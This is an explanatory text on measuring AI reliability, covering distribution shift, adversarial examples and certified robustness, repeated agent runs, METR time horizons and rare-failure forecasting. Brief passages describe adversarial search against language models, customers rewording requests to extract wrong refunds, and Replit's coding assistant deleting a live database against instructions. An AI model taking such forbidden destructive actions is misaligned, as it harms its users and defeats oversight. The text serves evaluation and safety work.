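Moving a system to a different hospital changes its inputs in obvious ways, but accuracy can also fall when testers try to keep the same kind of input. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a decade to compare image classifiers, which are systems that name the main object in a picture. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers through the same service to check the photographs using the original instructions.

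Every classifier did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. Chance could not explain drops this large, because a sample of that size has a margin of error of about one point. There was also little sign of overfitting to the old test set, which developers had used for years to choose between designs. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had had the longest to adapt to that test set, but they lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking barely changed.

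Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the original scores returned almost exactly. A minor difference in how workers selected photographs had therefore cost about as much accuracy as the field had gained in five years. The new scores followed a simple rule:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, so better models narrowed the gap, but slowly. If this relationship held beyond the models tested, a model with a perfect score on the old images would score only 91% on the new ones. Other evidence also suggests that better models reduce the problem without removing it. D'Amour and colleagues' larger models still lost a lot of accuracy on altered images. The second Epic model's performance varied less between sites than the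 first's, though local adjustment may partly explain this.

WILDS, a collection of ten data sets by Koh and colleagues, tests models under changes that arise in real work. The data include tissue slides from five hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and product reviews by different customers. In one example, a model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Models did substantially worse under the changed conditions in all ten data sets, and the training methods that researchers had designed to handle such changes did not close the gap.

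Koh and colleagues selected data sets in which performance fell, so WILDS cannot show how often a change lowers performance. They left out several others because the change made little difference, including one on recognising objects from a car in different places. Artificial changes are a poor substitute for testing on real ones, because a model that copes with blurred or noisy pictures may still fail on pictures from another source. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image set but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

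### Adversarial examples and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a system gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the altered picture usually looks the same to a person, but the classifier names a different object (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

Testers need a way to measure how slightly an input has been changed. To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm measures the size of a change to the photograph as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers. A change of size 1 could take one number from 0 to 1, or alter 1,000 numbers by about 0.03 each.

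Ordinary error is the average loss over test cases, where the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Robust error uses the worst loss that anyone could cause within a limit ε on the size of the change:

robust error = average over cases (x, y) of the maximum of loss(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y the right answer, f the classifier and δ the change. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right, but for each of 35 of those 90, some change within the limit makes it fail. Its ordinary error is 10% and its robust error is 45%.

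Random testing misses these failures because a picture can change in so many directions. A classifier might change its answer once the picture moves 0.5 in one particular direction. A random change of size 1 is spread over all 150,528 numbers in the picture, so it typically moves the picture only about 0.003 in that direction (1 divided by the square root of 150,528). If the boundary between answers is roughly flat, a tester could try a million random changes without causing a failure.

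In a directed search, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the picture would increase the classifier's error. It then shifts all the numbers slightly in the directions that increase the error and repeats the process, keeping the total change within the limit. Developers can also add the altered pictures to the training data, which is called adversarial training.

A failed search proves very little, because a better one might succeed. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. The robust error found by search is therefore a minimum. To find a maximum, testers need a proof that no change within the limit can alter the answer. If a search breaks 45 of 100 pictures and testers prove that another 48 cannot be broken, the robust error is between 45% and 52%.

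### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues improved a method that provides such proofs for classifiers of any size. The method builds a "smoothed" classifier from an existing one. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

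If the original classifier gives the most common answer for a share p of noisy copies, and there are only two possible answers, the smoothed classifier will give the same answer for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

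The proof uses the classifier that would be easiest to change among all those that could have produced the 90%. Its two answers are separated by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the picture's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, which is a distance of 0.64. If an attacker moves the picture 0.3 towards the boundary, about 75% of the copies still fall on the original side, and the majority answer stays the same. If the attacker moves it 0.64, the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same 90% would be at least as hard to change, so the guarantee holds however the original classifier works.

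With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's share:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(share of top answer) − Φ⁻¹(share of runner-up))

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, they can be 95% confident that p is at least about 0.88, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to roughly 0.6.

Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet, with the noise level chosen to suit each size of change:

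| Size of change | Proven right despite any such change | Right on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise protects against larger changes but hides details that the classifier needs, so accuracy on ordinary pictures falls. These figures were the best in the field in 2019. Later researchers certified larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022).

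The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an organisation that deploys the original one to save time gets no protection. It ensures only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong. It also does not cover every change that looks small. Brightening a picture by adding 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, to each of its 150,528 numbers is invisible to most people, but the change has a size of 388 ÷ 255 = 1.5, more than twice the certified radius of 0.64. A rotated picture or one from a new hospital's scanner usually differs by much more. Cohen and colleagues proved that the shares of votes alone cannot certify a larger radius. Researchers have since used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, but each proof still covers only changes defined in advance.

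### Whether worst-case tests exaggerate everyday risk

A robust error of 45% may make a system that sorts a user's own photographs look much more dangerous than it is. Nobody adjusts the pixels of an ordinary holiday photograph to fool a classifier, and random noise almost never changes them in the particular way that causes an error. The system's developer would learn more by testing it on pictures from new phones.

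The objection is much weaker when somebody gains from a failure. A person who wants money from the refund agent will choose the wording deliberately and can try again after each refusal. Once one wording works, others can copy it, so a failure that was absent from thousands of past requests could happen every day. Worst-case tests are most informative when an attacker has a motive, can reach the system and can make the change being tested. For example, an attacker who can only hold a printed picture up to a camera has much less control over the pixels than one who uploads a file.

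Small changes are harder to measure in text than in images, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request. As with images, directed search, in which people or programs revise their messages in response to a language model's replies, generally finds failures that a random sample of messages misses. Reworded instructions and faulty tools can also cause failures without an attacker, and testers can look for these by running an agent on the same task repeatedly.

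The shop should keep the results of such a search separate from its ordinary failure rate. Suppose testers try 2,000 messages and find three that each produce a wrong refund above $500. Three divided by 2,000 would not be a useful estimate of anything, because the testers chose the messages. The risk depends on how reliably those wordings produce a wrong refund and how many customers might use them. If one wording works every time, six customers using it in a month would put the shop over its limit of five severe failures.

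## Testing agents over repeated runs and long tasks

A message that gets a wrong refund on one attempt may fail on the next, and results for ordinary requests can vary in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that, given the same message and policy, approves a refund on three runs out of five and refuses it on the other two. Two customers with the same claim could then get different answers, and a test that runs each request only once can't reveal this.

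*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes studies of agents for often reporting only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

### The chance that every run succeeds

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a customer-service test of the same name and proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where an automatic check can pick out the attempt that works, but not customer service, where every attempt can take effect, for example by issuing a refund.

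Suppose two agents each handle 90% of requests correctly on average. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every request, while the other is predictable and always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%. For eight runs, pass^k is 0.9⁸ = 43% for the erratic agent and 90% for the predictable one. A clerk can handle the requests that the predictable agent always gets wrong, as with the app that fails only on torn receipts.

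If the shop runs each of its 200 test requests five times, it can easily tell the agents apart:

| Successful runs out of five | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 118 requests | 180 requests |
| Four | 66 | 0 |
| One to three | 16 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 20 |

Five runs of a single request would not be enough to reliably expose the erratic agent, since it gets all five right 59% of the time. Running each of the 200 requests five times shows how much the agent varies on the same request, but the shop still has only 200 different requests from which to judge how the agent will handle others.

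To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, testers calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed is 35%. Raising 18/20 to the eighth power gives 43%, but this method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

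The shop also has to define success strictly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and counted a run as successful only if the agent made exactly the required changes. By that rule, an agent that pays the right refund but also cancels another of the customer's orders has failed.

For wrong refunds, pass@k is useful again, because a dishonest customer needs only one success. If a false claim has a 5% chance of succeeding each time, a customer who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of being paid at least once.

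### Errors over many steps

An agent takes several steps within each run. To issue a refund, it might have to read the message, find the order, check the delivery record, apply the policy, calculate the amount and send the payment. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability s, the chance of completing n steps is sⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To get 98.9% of ten-step requests right, as the shop's limits require, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

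Real steps are seldom independent, so the same 99% success rate per step can produce very different success rates for whole tasks. Suppose the order database is down for one task in 100, and every step of that task fails while the other tasks run perfectly. Then 99% of steps succeed, and so do 99% of tasks. But if every 100-step task instead went wrong at exactly one step, which varied from task to task, 99% of steps would still succeed and every task would fail.

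Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if it repaired none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

One mistake in a long task can lead to more. Rabanser and colleagues mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative and emotional in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. A refund agent that opens the wrong order may then apply the policy and calculate the amount correctly, but for the wrong customer. Testers should therefore measure success on whole tasks rather than estimate it by multiplying the success rates of separate steps.

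### How the Princeton study measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions by browsing the web, reading files and running programs. Each model attempted each task five times.

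One framework divides agent reliability into four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. Twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, cover the four dimensions.

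The main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Over very many runs, the predictable agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. With only five runs, the erratic agent would score 0.71 on average, because a small sample tends to understate how much results vary.

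The published version corrects a mistake in how an earlier draft stated this calculation. However, one appendix still describes the score as adjusted for each model's accuracy, although the formula uses the same maximum variation for every model. Anyone comparing consistency scores from the draft and the final paper needs to know which calculation produced them.

Other consistency metrics compare the kinds of action an agent takes on each run, the order in which it takes them, and how much time and money it uses. An agent that succeeds on every run but uses very different amounts of time or money would score poorly on the last of these.

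For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum score of 1. They made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- A program changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
- Another program injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls.

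To measure safety, GPT-4o read the logs and looked for broken rules, such as failing to check a customer's identity. The score combines how often violations occur with how serious they are:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

The severity weights run from 0.25 to 1, so an agent that causes the most serious kind of harm on 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 for safety, which looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

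### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. The customer-service tasks in τ-bench allow only a limited set of actions, which may make consistent behaviour easier than on the open web. The leading models from all three developers had similar scores.

Consistency was low in every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues had turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it, but runs can still differ, for instance because a busy server groups and rounds calculations differently.

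Most models performed well despite tool faults and format changes, but several lost a lot of accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the tasks. The losses were larger on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy from the rewording.

The good results on tool faults may be partly due to a mild test. Under the published procedure, the system retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About nine in ten faults would clear, so only about 2% of all calls would fail permanently. The injected error also replaces the call, so the test does not cover cases where a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost. An agent that retries then may pay the customer twice. The shop should test this case separately and check the payment records rather than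 the agent's reply.

Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the refund agent's main risk.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used only two benchmarks and one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold could change the results considerably. The language model that judged violations could have made mistakes. They also turned off randomness, which may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Twenty-six airline tasks are also a small basis for comparing 15 models.

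The consistency formula may also understate progress because it counts repeated failure as perfect consistency. If a model that used to fail a task every time now succeeds on half its runs, it has improved, but its long-run consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. Some models in the study were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time. The finding that agents vary between runs is therefore stronger than the claim that reliability has barely improved, which depends partly on this scoring rule.

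Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given warning of real failures, including when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards and did not run the tests on those systems.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

These metrics still matter as models improve, because two agents with the same accuracy below 100% can have very different patterns of failure, as the erratic and predictable agents do. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the metrics would stop mattering at 100% accuracy, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. But they point out that agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

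Under the formula, an agent with average accuracy a must have a long-run consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at the shop's 98.9% at least 0.96. The objection therefore gets stronger as accuracy rises, at least for consistency. It doesn't apply to robustness, because an agent that is accurate on familiar requests may still fail when they are reworded. It also doesn't settle whether severe failures stay below the shop's limit of 1 in 10,000.

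*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, describes an earlier generation of models, and its title is now too sweeping. In the Princeton study, calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, and models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. The 2024 paper's warning applies best to consistency, since larger models still often vary as much as smaller ones or more.

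### Calibration, discrimination and handing over to a person

If an agent reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, the shop can send those requests to a clerk. Air Canada's chatbot gave no such warning. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages.

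An agent's stated confidence has to meet two requirements, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches results, so an agent is right on 80% of the requests for which it reports 80% confidence. To measure it, testers group requests by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Discrimination means that the agent tends to report higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the score that researchers used for the sepsis model.

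An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It is also no help in deciding which requests to check, because its AUROC is only 0.5. Another agent with the same accuracy might produce these results on 1,000 requests:

| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| 58% | 200 | 116 | 84 |

This agent is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.86. If the shop sends the 200 doubtful requests to clerks, the agent's error rate on the rest is 2% instead of 10%. The Brier score combines both qualities:

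Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and confidence is a number from 0 to 1. The agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, and the more informative agent scores 0.94.

At 50,000 requests a month, clerks would have to deal with the 10,000 that the agent hands over, and the agent would still make 800 mistakes on the remaining 40,000. The shop can tolerate only five severe failures a month, so it needs to know how many of those confident mistakes involve large refunds, which a good average confidence score doesn't show.

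Newer models in the Princeton study, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning they estimated more accurately how often they succeed overall. Discrimination, the ability to predict which tasks they would fail, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. Faulty tests can also distort these measures. A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident agent look overconfident, so measured calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues left out the flawed τ-bench tasks.

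Each agent was asked for its confidence after it had finished the task. In a shop, that would be after the payment. The shop should ask before the payment and measure calibration and discrimination at that point, because the results may differ. It could also run the decision three times before paying and send the case to a clerk if the decisions differ. This would catch many mistakes that vary between runs but none that the agent makes every time.

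### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how models' success rates change with task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which predicted success is 80%. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

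To find the horizons, METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is always shorter:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
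|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, earlier task set | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures from METR's report on the model. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from an adjusted value and percentage change in METR's (2026) analysis of its own method. Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon of any model on METR's list at the time.

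A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With this pattern, it would succeed in all eight runs of a task at least about a third of the time, compared with only 0.4% if it had an even chance on every task.

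The confidence intervals on METR's horizon estimates often run from half the estimate to double it, mainly because the result depends heavily on which tasks are included. When METR left out the public tasks, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimates. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimated success rate on long tasks and lowered it on short ones. The wide gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.6 is therefore partly a product of the method.

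Two outside analyses help separate the firmer findings from the weaker ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time of horizons by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those human times were consistently wrong. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. A small change in ability could greatly shift an 80% horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes.

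The task set that METR used for these figures has also become too easy for the best models. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but models were weaker on work that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

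METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, little need for background knowledge, and results that a program can score. OpenAI's figures for its own research work are lower than the horizons might suggest. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The curve for Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, would predict about 70% success on a three-hour task.

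In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, especially at 80% success. The gap is real, but the two measures count different things, because OpenAI's agents faced different tasks and a run that needed any human help did not count as completed. The same figures show rapid improvement on real work, so they are stronger evidence against converting METR's hours directly into working hours than against the upward trend.

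Even an 80% horizon has limited use for the shop. A refund might take a clerk five minutes, well within Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, but an agent that failed on one request in five would fail far more often than the shop allows. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

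## Estimating how often a system will fail after release

The shop's limit for severe failures is 1 in 10,000 requests, but its test has only 200 requests. An agent that paid a wrong refund above $500 once in every 100 requests, which is 100 times the limit, would still have a 13% chance of completing the test without making one. After release, it would make about 500 of those payments a month. To rule out such a high failure rate, the shop needs a much longer test or a way to learn more from each test case.

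### The rule of three

If the agent fails severely on a share p of requests, and the failures are independent, its chance of handling n requests without a severe failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can work out how high p could be before a clean result became unlikely, which usually means a chance below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is

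p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 requests with no severe failure, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures is 1.5%, or 750 a month. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the agent has to handle about 30,000 requests without a severe failure.

If the agent fails once, the test has to be longer. When the expected number of failures is m (that is, n × p), the chance of seeing at most one is e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m). This falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so the shop needs 47,400 requests. Similar calculations give the other rows:

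| Severe failures in the test | Requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 169,600 |

These limits have 95% confidence, which means that an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass any one of the tests by luck about one time in 20. The chance that a particular agent is within the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on how good the shop's agents usually are.

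The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 30,000 requests, sees one failure and carries on to 47,400, it gives the agent two chances to pass. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The shortest test also rejects many good agents. An agent with one severe failure per 20,000 requests fails half as often as the shop allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without a severe failure. If the test uses 169,600 requests and allows up to ten severe failures, the agent's chance of passing rises to 77%.

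A test of 30,000 requests is feasible for software. The shop receives that many in about 18 days, and a computer can run the agent on saved copies of requests much faster. Clerks don't have to check every decision, because a severe failure always involves paying more than $500, and a program can pick out those payments. If 2% of requests concern purchases above $500, clerks would have at most about 600 payments to check, plus any payment above $500 on a smaller order.

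The shop can also shorten the test by changing the system around the agent. If a clerk approves large refunds and catches 80% of the wrong ones, the agent's own limit is 1 in 2,000, and a test of 6,000 requests is enough. Alternatively, the payment system could block any refund larger than the purchase price. Severe failures could then happen only on the 2% of requests about expensive purchases. The limit for those requests is 1 in 200, so the shop could test only 600 of them.

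### What the rule assumes

The calculation applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If the 30,000 requests all came from spring, it gives no limit on the failure rate in December. The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every severe failure. If the grader misses half of them, the shop needs 60,000 requests with no recorded failure to support the same limit.

Repeated runs of the same requests don't count towards the 30,000, and a change of model or instructions restarts the count.

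### Failure rates too low to test

By the same arithmetic, testing cannot prove that a system is safe when the limit is much stricter. For the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a test would need to run for three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 340 years to complete it.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such rates for software. They also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from its record as engineers find and fix faults, but these models still needed far too much testing. Having separate teams write several versions of a program did not solve the problem either, because the calculation then depends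 on the versions failing independently.

On a web page that Butler oversaw, NASA concluded that engineers should build life-critical software with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a design meets its specification. The shop could use formal methods on the small program that blocks refunds above the purchase price, but nobody can write a complete specification for a refund agent's replies to customers.

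In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need over 12 years to drive that far.

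Showing that a self-driving car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes even longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, developers would need about five billion miles, by a standard approximation, to distinguish its roughly 43 deaths from the 54 expected with human drivers over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the measure, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries.

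According to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, no developer of self-driving cars had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time. Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. A car with ten times the death rate of human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving 10 million miles without a death.

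The distances have since grown, mainly because companies put driverless cars into public service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles. At the rates used in 2016, human drivers would be expected to be involved in crashes causing about one death and 77 injuries over that distance. That is enough driving for a useful comparison of injuries, but still too little for deaths. Most of those miles were driven after deployment, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated.

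For ordinary software, people mostly disagree about where measurement stops being useful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He worried that standards would therefore leave measurement out, and that engineers who merely followed the standards would miss chances to reduce risk. These positions are compatible, and since a limit of 1 in 10,000 is modest by aviation's standards, the shop has no good reason to skip the test.

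### Forecasting from each message's chance of failure

A company that answers millions of messages a day cares about much rarer failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast them from small tests. A single run shows only whether a message caused a failure that time, but the chance that the message causes one can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the message's elicitation probability.

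A model might refuse a dangerous request on 999 runs and comply on the thousandth. An ordinary test would probably record a pass, even though the chance of the model complying on any given run (the elicitation probability) is 0.1%. Such small chances add up over many messages. If each of 50,000 harmless-looking messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%.

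The forecast depends on how risk rises towards the worst messages in a test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values. Under fairly general conditions, it predicts that the highest scores in a large collection will follow one of three patterns. In the one that Jones and colleagues expect here, called the Gumbel pattern, the riskiest messages fall close to a straight line:

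ln(share of messages with a score above s) = a × s + b

They fit the line's parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to messages too rare to have appeared in the test.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 messages produces the first two rows below. The chance of failure rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ as messages become ten times rarer, so the exponent shrinks by a third. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third again at each further step:

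| How rare the message is | Its chance of causing a failure on one run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A few hundred runs are too few to measure a one-in-a-million chance of failure. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose a specific harmful answer and calculated the probability that the model would produce it, which takes one pass through the model. That probability leaves out the many other wordings in which the model could give the same dangerous information.

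Their main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

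For the single riskiest message, 72% of the straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The remaining errors could be very large, so the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

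The straight line had a much bigger advantage in forecasting how many messages would routinely cause a failure. It was typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, closer to real use. They sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked for a keyword that would make the answer useful. From small subsets, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

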